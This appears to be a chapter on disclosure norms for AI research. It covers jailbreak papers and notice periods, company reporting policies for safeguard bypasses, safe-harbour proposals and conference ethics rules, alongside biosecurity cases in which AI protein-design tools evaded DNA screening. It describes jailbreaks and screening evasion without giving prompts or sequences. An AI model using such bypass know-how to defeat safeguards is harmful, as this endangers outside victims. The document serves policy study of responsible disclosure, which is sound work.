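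Critics also used arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous and should be released for that reason, because researchers needed the tools to prepare defences. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show how easily a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also rebuilt the model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

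OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse but no evidence that anyone there had misused the model, and those discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning had created a small attention hazard. They also acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, though they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

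It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because the lack of activity on the forums could mean either that caution worked or that the fear was exaggerated. By the last release, OpenAI accepted that withholding the full model would not stop a motivated group, because it had already described the model and released the smaller versions.

The comparison with software was also weak. During a software embargo, a vendor repairs a specific flaw. OpenAI had no vendor to notify and nothing to patch. It hoped that researchers would study the risks and that the public would learn to distrust what it read. Nobody could say how long the delay should be, because that work had no clear end.

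Staged release also depends on keeping the withheld version secret. In 2022 Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on the company's own servers. The model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with software

The GPT-2 dispute led Shevlane and Dafoe to ask when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Their test has three main parts. The first, counterfactual possession, is whether someone would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it or hearing it from others. The second, absorption and application capacity, is how well they could understand and use it. The third is whether an effective fix exists, how many people will work on one, and how hard it would be to distribute. The first two parts apply to defenders as well as attackers.

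Software flaws usually do well on this test. Attackers can often find them independently, vendors can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks do much worse. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed normal practice in computer security.

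Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research would often resemble the locks. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits rather than faulty code. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no one can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. A detector might help, but attackers can train their system to evade it, and screening every call would mean surveillance and false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

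In a hypothetical example of the test, a university group trains a program that reads 20 of a person's emails and writes new ones in the same style. Fraudsters could use the program to pose as a manager who needs an invoice paid.

| Question | Flaw in a home router | Program that imitates a person's emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often | Governments probably, most fraudsters not |
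| Could they apply it? | Only with working attack code | With difficulty from the paper, easily with the trained program |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | The vendor may not know of the flaw | Large email companies could build it themselves |
| Is there a fix, and does it spread? | A patch, which most owners can install | Detectors are unreliable, and each company must change its own habits |

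These answers count against releasing the trained program. Fraudsters would gain a tool they could not have built, while the best-equipped defenders would gain little. But companies can easily protect themselves by telephoning the manager before paying. They need a public warning to adopt this practice, and the warning can leave out the method. The group should therefore publish the warning and withhold the program from everyone except, perhaps, email companies, with whom it could be shared privately.

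The test is most useful here because it gives different results for different parts of the work, but it includes no method for combining them. Researchers who disagree about how many fraudsters could rebuild the program from the paper may reasonably disagree about whether to publish the paper.

### Proposals for AI publication norms

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) looked for models outside computer security. Their paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, covered AI-generated video, audio, images and text. They borrowed the idea of safety levels set by a recognised body from biosafety, the rules for handling dangerous microbes. A laboratory that works with Ebola follows stricter rules than one that works with a harmless bacterium. Similarly, a risky AI system could require stricter handling, and researchers could apply for clearance to see everything at a given level. Ovadya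 and Whittlestone also wanted outside experts to assess risks, as review boards do for research on human subjects.

The practices that Ovadya and Whittlestone borrowed are mostly ways to prevent laboratory accidents. Biosafety rules govern who may enter a room and what they must wear, and they work even if everyone outside knows what the room contains. They offer little guidance on what to leave out of a paper. Biologists' attempts to answer that question had gone badly, as the bird flu dispute showed. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned that they had not checked how well any of the borrowed practices worked.

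Researchers who shared a model on request often had to vet strangers by searching for them online, so Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed that funders pay for a shared vetting system. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds a reason to have a neutral board do the vetting. If a developer chooses who gets early access, auditors may fear losing it for reporting something unflattering.

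The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, issued six recommendations in 2021. It divided them among three groups:

- Researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers and discuss its possible harmful consequences.
- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project, and commend staff who identify them.
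- Conferences and journals should make such discussion part of peer review, and set up a separate process for assessing risky papers.

Biologists had already tried both early review and a separate process for risky papers. The separate process seems to be the hardest part to carry out, since few biology journals ever wrote a policy for it.

The Partnership also saw why coordinated disclosure was difficult to apply to AI. A researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, but nobody is responsible for people believing realistic fake videos. Telling other researchers who work on detection would require someone to check their identities, and asking around to find them could reveal the danger. The Partnership suggested a pool of experts, bound by non-disclosure agreements, who could advise on difficult cases. It also worried that a company might call its secrecy responsible when it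 really wanted to protect its intellectual property.

### Why flaws in learned models fit disclosure badly

A safeguard bypass at least has an obvious recipient, the company that runs the model. But a company that receives a report may not be able to fix the flaw. In *Securing AI* (2022), CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, compared ordinary software flaws with flaws in machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It found four differences:

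- A patch often closes only part of the hole, and may be expensive or make the model perform worse.
- Vendors may be unable or unwilling to patch at all, so many systems stay vulnerable.
- Some models adapt to each user, so a flaw in one copy may be absent from another.
- Published attacks tend to be brittle and often fail outside the laboratory.

The prediction about partial patches has held up well. Anthropic's fix for the Fable 5 bypass, for example, was not quite complete and caused extra false alarms. A deadline means less when a fix is partial, because by day 90 the developer may have reduced the problem without ending it. A researcher who waits for a complete fix might never publish.

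The other differences apply less well to today's chatbots. Millions of people use the same hosted model, so a bypass that works for one person will probably work for many others. Jailbreaks are also much less brittle than the attacks CSET had in mind, some of which failed when the lighting changed. But a developer that hosts its own model can install a new safeguard for every user at once, which is easier than persuading router owners to update their devices.

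CSET concluded that researchers should inform users as well as vendors, because users would have to protect themselves from flaws that vendors could not fix. It also concluded that researchers should make more effort to include working attacks, because defenders often cannot tell whether a particular model is vulnerable without trying one. This advice is sensible when the user is the likely victim, such as a company whose image-recognition system an outsider can fool. With a safeguard bypass, the user may be the attacker, and the people at risk may never have used the model. Those people cannot install a patch or switch to another product, and a working attack is of no use to them.

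## Jailbreak papers adopt notice before publication, 2023 to 2025

Jailbreaks became a popular subject on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and academics began writing papers about them. Over the next three years, many of these academics settled into a routine. They told the affected developers shortly before posting a paper, left out some of the prompts, and included an ethics statement defending their decision to publish. They borrowed private notice from software security, but often without the fixed period that field allows for repairs. Few companies' reporting policies mentioned jailbreaks.

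### A routine that nobody wrote down

Notice shortly before posting mainly spares the developer a surprise, and it is much weaker than the fixed deadlines of coordinated disclosure. In a few days the developer can block the exact prompts in a paper, but it probably cannot retrain a model, and slightly different prompts may keep working.

Researchers had not agreed on the details either. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) summarised conversations among red teamers, who attack AI models to find their flaws. They had very different impressions of whether and when to warn a company, and of whether to release findings, methods or prompts. Companies also varied in how they handled reports and whether they replied.

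Some researchers responded with great caution, showing sensitive work only to a few close contacts. This made the work harder to reproduce and could delay warnings to the public. Researchers also had an incentive to study milder attacks than the ones that mattered most. Many people waited to see what the first researchers to publish had done, then copied them, which probably explains how a routine could spread without a written rule. A week's notice could therefore become normal because the first authors gave a week, whether or not anyone could fix a model in that time.

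These conversations were informal and left out people who had avoided such research because of the risks. But they show that in March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, experienced researchers still had no common practice.

### What authors report in their papers

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, checked whether researchers who attack and defend language models follow the ethical habits of computer security. They collected 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024, from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. For each paper they recorded whether it discussed ethics or misuse, whether the authors said they had told a vendor before publishing, and whether the code was available.

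None of the 80 papers clearly stated that the authors had notified a vendor. About half (51%) did not discuss ethics, and only 37% mentioned possible misuse. Some researchers writing about defences asserted that their work carried no risk, while others worried that attackers could study a defence to get around it.

The zero doesn't measure how often jailbreak authors gave notice. Many of the papers tested older models that anyone can download, or small ones that the researchers had trained themselves, so there was often no obvious company to warn. An author may also have sent an email without mentioning it in the paper. More importantly, Lent and colleagues searched for words such as "adversarial" and "backdoor" rather than "jailbreak", and they left out preprints, which include many attack papers. The study is good evidence that notice was not a habit at NLP conferences, but much weaker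 evidence about jailbreak papers posted straight to the internet. Still, authors who attacked OpenAI's commercial models had an obvious company to tell, and they didn't mention notice either.

Lent and colleagues found a good example of coordinated disclosure outside their sample. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues discovered a way to extract part of a commercial language model. They reported it to OpenAI and released their paper only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. However, the flaw was not a jailbreak and may have been easier to contain than one.

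Notice was a more familiar idea in computer security. For *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. Authors reported on ethics inconsistently, concentrating on approval from an ethics board, protection of human subjects, and disclosure to vendors. They said little about how a project's harms compared with its benefits.

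That gap matters more for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws because one developer's fix removes less of the danger. An ethics statement that mentions only an email to the developer therefore leaves out the main question of whether the paper's benefits justify the remaining risk. Some authors may have considered this without writing it down, since Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that published ethics sections omit many of the discussions that went into them.

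### The advice to give 60 to 90 days' notice

Lent and colleagues recommended that authors contact the relevant companies 60 to 90 days before publication and state in the paper that they had done so. For a downloadable model, they recommended that authors make a reasonable effort to reach whoever produced or hosts it, for example by filing a bug report, posting on the site where people download the model, or emailing the researchers who made it. They advised authors who cannot coordinate with a company to try to warn other affected parties and then decide whether to publish.

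Suppose a doctoral student finds a jailbreak that works on eight models, one of them downloadable. On day 1 she writes to all eight developers. Three reply within a week, two send automated messages, and three do not answer. By day 60 the three that replied have installed new filters. The maker of the downloadable model has released a safer version, but nobody can recall the old one from the thousands of people who have copies. If she publishes on day 90, her paper is far less useful against three of the models than it would have been on day 1, but about as useful against the rest.

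A notice period of this length is much better than a few days, but it is not enough on its own to settle whether to publish. Lent and colleagues identified two of the difficulties. A developer may be able to remove a weakness only through retraining that is too expensive to attempt. NLP researchers also gain credit for testing many models at once, but disclosure depends on personal correspondence, which takes longer with each company they add.

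They also wanted authors to release working code when appropriate, and to explain why if they did not. They took their reasoning from computer security, where criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from its description, but busy defenders need code they can run. They thought an author who considers the code too dangerous to release should ask whether the paper should be published at all. The field did badly by this standard, because 36% of the 80 papers had no usable public code.

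This advice, like CSET's, suits attacks on models that many organisations run themselves better than jailbreaks of models that only the developer hosts. The 36% is also a poor measure of caution, because Lent and colleagues counted broken links and empty repositories as missing code, and those are more likely to reflect carelessness than restraint. If authors had to explain missing code, as Lent and colleagues demand, readers could tell whether they had judged it too dangerous to release or had simply failed to upload it.

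### Where companies accept reports

Researchers can give notice only if there is someone to notify. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

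Of the companies studied, 64% had some kind of reporting channel. About 40% of all the companies ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports. Another 16% had a policy for receiving reports but paid nothing, and the rest of those with a channel gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies that make the underlying models, 48% did so, and only 8% had no reporting channel.

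Piao and colleagues compared the policies by sorting their text into 15 standard elements, such as scope, promised response time and legal protection. They then divided the relevant passages of the 48 policies that mentioned AI into 422 short units and labelled each by theme. Two of the researchers separately labelled the same 100 random units. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, which is high enough to trust the labels. One researcher then labelled the remaining units alone.

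The companies treated different AI flaws very differently. The table gives the number of times that policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of them.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, in which planted text takes control of a model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
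| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that could hurt their customers or expose their own secrets, but they were much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks, where the likely victim is an outsider. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That reasoning holds if the worst result is offensive text, but not if the user wants help with a weapon, because the harm comes from what the user does after the session ends.

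OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are a poor fit for bug bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It sent reports of these problems to a separate channel that paid no reward. Anthropic took the opposite view and ran a bounty for universal jailbreaks. By September 2025 OpenAI had also launched a programme for safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But joining a programme can restrict publication, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in 2026 that most reporting routes required overly broad NDAs.

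Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 359 research papers from four security conferences and 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm involving AI. They could link about 320 of the incidents to companies whose policies mentioned AI. Researchers and companies both concentrated on technical attacks, but most incidents involved other problems, including discriminatory or toxic content (26%) and misinformation (15%). Companies were slow to update their policies. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model, but no company in the sample clearly invited reports of such attacks until 2023. The delay was shorter for problems specific to chatbots.

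The mismatch with incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice a false or offensive answer than a technical attack that a company quietly fixed. Papers from security conferences, meanwhile, naturally concentrate on technical attacks.

The policy counts also have limits. A policy may cover AI without mentioning it. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, fixed AI flaws that its policy had not mentioned. Piao and colleagues could not see private bounty programmes or internal testing, and a published address does not guarantee a reply. The jailbreak result is based on only 11 mentions, though some came from the largest developers. Many of the 264 companies only build on other companies' models, so the 64% does not show how likely a frontier developer is to accept a jailbreak report. Those developers'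 own policies on jailbreaks are a much better guide.

### Safe harbour for researchers

Some researchers kept quiet because they feared punishment. Most leading AI companies' terms of service forbade users to bypass safeguards, so even one successful jailbreak test broke the rules. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work. Replacing the accounts was difficult and cost hundreds of dollars.

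Researchers also worried about being sued. US law lets companies sue over unauthorised access to computers and over the circumvention of technical locks on copyrighted works. In its legal fight with the *New York Times*, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy is not a law and doesn't stop companies from suing.

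A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Several AI companies offered one in 2024, but mainly for traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to make two broader promises, covering research on any behaviour that their usage policies prohibit.

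Under the proposal, a company would promise legally not to sue researchers who complied with its disclosure policy. It would also make a technical promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any account suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal.

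Criminals might pose as researchers. Lawsuits can handle this well because a court can judge afterwards whether someone followed the rules, and a criminal would have trouble showing that they did. Account suspensions are harder because a company has to decide during the conversation whether to cut off someone who is asking about nerve agents, and it may not be able to tell a chemist testing safeguards from a poisoner.

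Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would use its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on social media data. The arrangement seems workable for established academics, but it would do little for a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak by accident. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that companies could also choose only a few friendly partners. An independent appeals process would help people outside such arrangements, but only after they had lost access.

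A safe harbour would also strengthen the norm of giving notice, because researchers would lose their protection if they published too early. No new law would be needed. But the 90 days would only delay publication, and the proposal did not settle which prompts or outputs an author should leave out afterwards.

By 2025 safe harbour clauses had become common in company policies that mentioned AI. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of those policies and 18% of the others. The clauses may not help someone who reports a jailbreak, because only three of the policies explicitly accept such reports.

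### One report for several companies

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a system for reporting such flaws. The paper had 34 authors from universities, non-profits and companies. The proposed system combined safe harbour with a standard report form, a disclosure programme at each developer, and a central body to pass reports between developers.

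Researchers use the form to report which system has the flaw, when they found it, how to reproduce it, and which of the company's policies the output violates. They should also measure how often the flaw appears. Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a developer needs to know whether a jailbreak worked in 3 attempts out of 100 or in 90. A common form would also make it easier to recognise when two reports from different companies describe the same flaw.

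Stanford CRFM's summary of the proposals recommends that each developer publish a policy and provide a dedicated interface for reports. An ordinary email address is inadequate because a researcher may want to stay anonymous while still answering the developer's questions. Developers should accept reports about safety as well as security, which would remove the main obstacle Piao and colleagues found to reporting jailbreaks.

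The central body, called a Disclosure Coordination Center, would do for AI much of what CERT/CC does for software. It would send each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies that needed it, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and help handle requests for more time. A student who finds a flaw in eight models could send one report instead of eight, and a developer that ignores email from strangers might answer the center.

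If such a centre forwarded complete instructions to everyone who might be affected, many people could have a working jailbreak before anyone had a fix. Sending the instructions only to those who can repair a model, and a short warning to the others, would be safer. The centre would also need a rule for developers that move at different speeds. Publishing after seven of eight have fixed a flaw puts the eighth's model at risk, but waiting for the eighth lets the slowest company control the date. CERT/CC deals with this problem in software by setting a fixed deadline, which suits jailbreaks less well because publishing one does little for the people at risk.

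### British advice on bypass programmes

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published principles for developers' programmes that receive reports of safeguard bypasses, whether or not they pay for them. The principles appeared in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* explains that the two agencies drew on the NCSC's existing guidance on software flaws and on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

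Their first advice was that a developer should not invite outsiders to report bypasses until it has mature ways of managing security and handling disclosures, or it may mishandle the reports. It should also review its own safeguards first and address the weaknesses it finds. Otherwise it would pay outsiders to find what its staff could have found, and serious reports might get lost among routine ones.

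Participants in a programme need a clearly defined scope so that they know what counts as success. Success is harder to define for a bypass than for a software flaw. Getting a stranger's password is plainly a breach, but people can disagree about whether a vague answer about a toxin is dangerous help. The agencies also wanted reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools to copy and share it. Easy sharing speeds up repairs but makes leaks easier, so a developer would have to limit who can use those tools.

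The agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could take considerable effort, and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where people will use the model, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be. The last question matters most to an author, because a developer could follow every one of these principles and still have no policy on when a researcher may publish.

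Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, told Rowe that AI can quickly turn demonstration attacks published online into usable weapons. If so, developers have less time to respond between a paper's publication and its misuse.

### What conferences can refuse

In computer science, conferences publish much of the important work, and their programme committees do the job of a biology journal's editors and referees. Security conferences began to take ethics more seriously after a dispute over the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Researchers had tested, without the developers' consent, whether they could slip flaws into the kernel. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper, which was later withdrawn. The researchers' own ethics board had decided that the work did not involve human subjects.

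The symposium then set up a committee to examine papers that reviewers flag for ethical concerns. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report that other leading security conferences made similar changes. But the Linux dispute was mainly about how the researchers had treated the people they studied. A jailbreak paper can help a criminal even if the researchers treated everyone involved well.

The USENIX Security Symposium went furthest in writing rules for disclosure. Its 2025 guidelines told authors to report a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, unless they had strong reasons to wait. The committee could reject a paper or ask for revisions if the authors had not told the responsible parties before submission and could not justify the delay. This rule protects reviewers as well as protecting the public from early publication. Lent and colleagues describe the dilemma of a reviewer who learns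 from a confidential manuscript that their employer's product has a serious flaw. If the authors have already told the company, the reviewer does not have to choose between breaking confidence and leaving users exposed.

For 2026, USENIX listed jailbreaks among the subjects it would consider and required every paper to include an ethical appendix. Authors had to consider everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, describe the harms they had not prevented, and give separate reasons for doing the work and for publishing it. They also had to report whom they had told about a flaw and what had happened. USENIX acknowledged in its guidelines that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish finished research. An appendix of this kind comes much closer to an assessment of misuse than a sentence saying that a vendor was notified. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research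 is getting new ethics rules* notes that two other leading conferences, IEEE Security and Privacy and ACM CCS, had also stressed ethical review in their calls for papers.

In the preliminary call for its 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, and refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers must still evaluate the ethics of every submission, including the work's implications, which is broad enough to cover misuse. The committee may reject a paper on ethical grounds. Researchers doing routine work will save some effort, but a reviewer who worries about a jailbreak paper may have to ask for the analysis that every author previously had to supply.

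In its 2026 call for research materials, USENIX said it would reject accepted papers if their authors withheld materials without a satisfactory reason, but it allowed exceptions for ethical concerns such as code that exploits an unpatched flaw. In the 2027 call, USENIX lets authors keep materials private because of "adversarial risk" and asks them to show those materials to reviewers in confidence if they can. Reviewers can then check a jailbreak without the prompts being made public. This answers part of the biologists' objection to redaction, though later researchers still cannot repeat the work.

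NLP conferences had weaker ethics rules than security conferences. Lent and colleagues wrote in 2025 that strict ethics requirements were not the norm in NLP, and half the papers in their sample had passed peer review without discussing ethics. An author who expected trouble at a security conference could submit to an NLP conference instead. Even among security researchers, the outcome may depend on who reviews the paper, since Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that the people they interviewed judged ethical questions inconsistently.

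USENIX can therefore reject an attack paper over its potential harm, but it has little power to delay one. Authors may request an embargo, which for 2027 lasts at most until the conference opens on August 11. The call for papers has no procedure for the committee to impose one while a developer works on a fix. USENIX also allows authors to post preprints during review, so a jailbreak may already be public when the committee rejects the paper as too harmful.

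## AI enters biology and details move to restricted access, 2022 to 2026

The closest counterpart in biology to a jailbreak paper appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025. Microsoft-led researchers had found that AI protein-design tools could get past the software DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. They warned suppliers privately, helped them repair the software, and published two years after the discovery. The team left the most sensitive material with a non-profit that decides who can see it. Officials had failed to set up that kind of restricted access for the bird flu papers in 2012.

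### Private notice and two rounds of patching

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies such as Twist Bioscience, which checks who the customer is and uses software to assess whether the sequence could produce something harmful. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), thinks this is a good point for a check because a dangerous design does no harm until someone makes it.

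In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity and asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available design tools could produce versions of a well-known toxin that screening software would miss. Horvitz recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that thousands of versions passed the checks at Twist and another large supplier. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, saw the paper at the workshop. He told the team, "You probably don't want to distribute this", according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

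The team organised its response the way emergency teams handle software flaws. It showed the paper to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, and worked with suppliers and the makers of screening software. Wittmann says all the major screening platforms had a patch within two weeks.

That was very fast, but it only showed that the software could catch versions of one toxin. To test the repair more broadly, the team chose 72 proteins, including ten from viruses and 62 toxins that were under export controls or of similar concern. The AI tools generated more than 75,000 variants, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The team then used computer predictions to pick the variants most likely to work like the originals, because those were the most important for the software to catch.

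Before the patches, some programs flagged almost none of these variants, while others did better. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that about 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences still got through afterwards. Nobody made any of the proteins, so this figure measures how well the software catches designs that another program rated as dangerous. Anywhere from none to most of those designs could be working toxins.

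Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The team had first told the people who could write a repair, then waited until it existed before telling those who needed to install it. This meant fewer people knew about the flaw while it was still open, but some suppliers went on using vulnerable software for months without knowing it.

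### Eighteen months deciding what to print

Wittmann says the team wrote a paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to include. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave contradictory advice. Some wanted full publication so that people could repeat the work and build defences, while others thought the possible consequences were too severe.

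The team released a cautious preprint in December 2024. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz gives a milder account on the podcast. He says the team had explained why it withheld sensitive details, and the referees wanted some of them. Both accounts describe the old objection to redaction.

Its answer was to print more than the preprint had contained and restrict the rest. For each item, the authors asked whether making it public would change the risk at all, given that the design tools were already free to download. A lot of material passed this test. Three kinds did not:

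- The redesigned sequences, which would save a misuser the work of generating them.
- The sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had caught, which would help more.
- The complete code, which would spare a misuser from assembling the tools.

Anyone who wants this material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said the process focuses on reasons to deny access, because most people with a genuine research purpose should be able to get it. Applicants without an institutional affiliation can explain why they have none. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them.

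Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the scheme's rules for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for handing the archive to another trusted organisation if IBBIS cannot continue. Horvitz and his colleagues gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme indefinitely. Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

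The IBBIS scheme settles who qualifies, who decides and who does the work, which were all unresolved in 2012. But its task was also easier, because suppliers already had the patches and fewer people needed the details. The withheld files matter most to people who build or test screening software, a much smaller group than the laboratories and health officials who wanted the bird flu details.

IBBIS is also not entirely the disinterested third party that Paul Keim proposed after the botulinum toxin dispute, because Alexanian coauthored the paper and the team that wrote it provided the endowment. Giving reasons for every refusal helps protect against favouritism, but rejected applicants must still appeal to the organisation that rejected them.

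### How outside experts judged the study

Alfonso Valencia, who directs life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025) that the patches worked in the cases tested but did not solve the problem completely or in general. He also objected to the decision to withhold software so that others could not develop countermeasures, and took it as further evidence that such defences are weak.

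He is right that a defence is fragile if it depends on attackers not seeing a file. But Wittmann's team never claimed that restricted access would stop a skilled designer, who could rebuild the process from public tools. They wanted to avoid doing that work for less skilled people. They also agree with Valencia about the patches. Wittmann wants several layers of defence besides DNA screening, and James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, wants the test repeated every six months, because the study's design tools were two years old when the paper came out.

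Other critics doubted how much danger the designs posed. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that many of the proteins might be impossible to make in useful quantities, a question the study had not considered. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, called laboratory tests an important reality check, but thought treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. Redaction is therefore not the only obstacle to checking such a paper, since the decisive experiment for some hazards may be one that nobody should do.

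Diggans said that Twist has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and he thinks the number of people really trying to misuse DNA synthesis may be close to zero. The low number of referrals is good evidence that blatant attempts are rare. It is weaker evidence about the kind of order in this study, because an order that passes screening isn't referred to anyone.

The organisations involved have since tried to make the next response less improvised. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, founded in 2024, maintains a shared definition of which sequences are dangerous. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) explains that flaws in these tools tend to affect several at once, which is also true of jailbreaks. The consortium's members have already coordinated a response to a second study, led by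 BGU, on "split toxins". They now have standard agreements for sharing data about flaws, and are setting up a permanent working group of testers and toolmakers. According to Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, the consortium has more than 30 member organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

### The toxic molecules of 2022

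Sean Ekins and his colleagues had faced a similar decision in 2022 and handled it much more simply. After their drug-discovery article appeared, people interested in chemical weapons contacted Ekins. In less than six hours, the researchers' AI tool had proposed 40,000 molecules that met criteria based on nerve agents, according to Michigan Public. These included VX, a known chemical weapon, and many unknown molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic.

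The team published the result as a warning. The researchers made none of the molecules and kept the structures out of the paper. David Relman of Stanford University said they thought the structures were "way too dangerous" to release.

Withholding the structures was sensible, since readers could understand the warning without them. But the authors alone decided what to withhold and who could see it. Outsiders could not judge from the article how realistic the molecules were. The team also had no obvious company to warn, because it had not defeated a particular product that someone could patch.

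An access committee like the one at IBBIS would have helped researchers who wanted to check the molecules, but it would not have stopped people from contacting Ekins. The idea attracted them, and the article had to reveal the idea to work as a warning. Only publishing less, or nothing, would have prevented those contacts.

### US policy from 2024 to 2026

US rules placed few requirements on authors like these. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a new policy covering DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy gave the highest priority to experiments that could make any pathogen significantly more likely to cause a pandemic. According to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, it only recommended oversight for computer models that could help someone design new agents.

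The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which directed the science office to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready. The 2026 replacement dropped the DURC category and left publication decisions to the journals.

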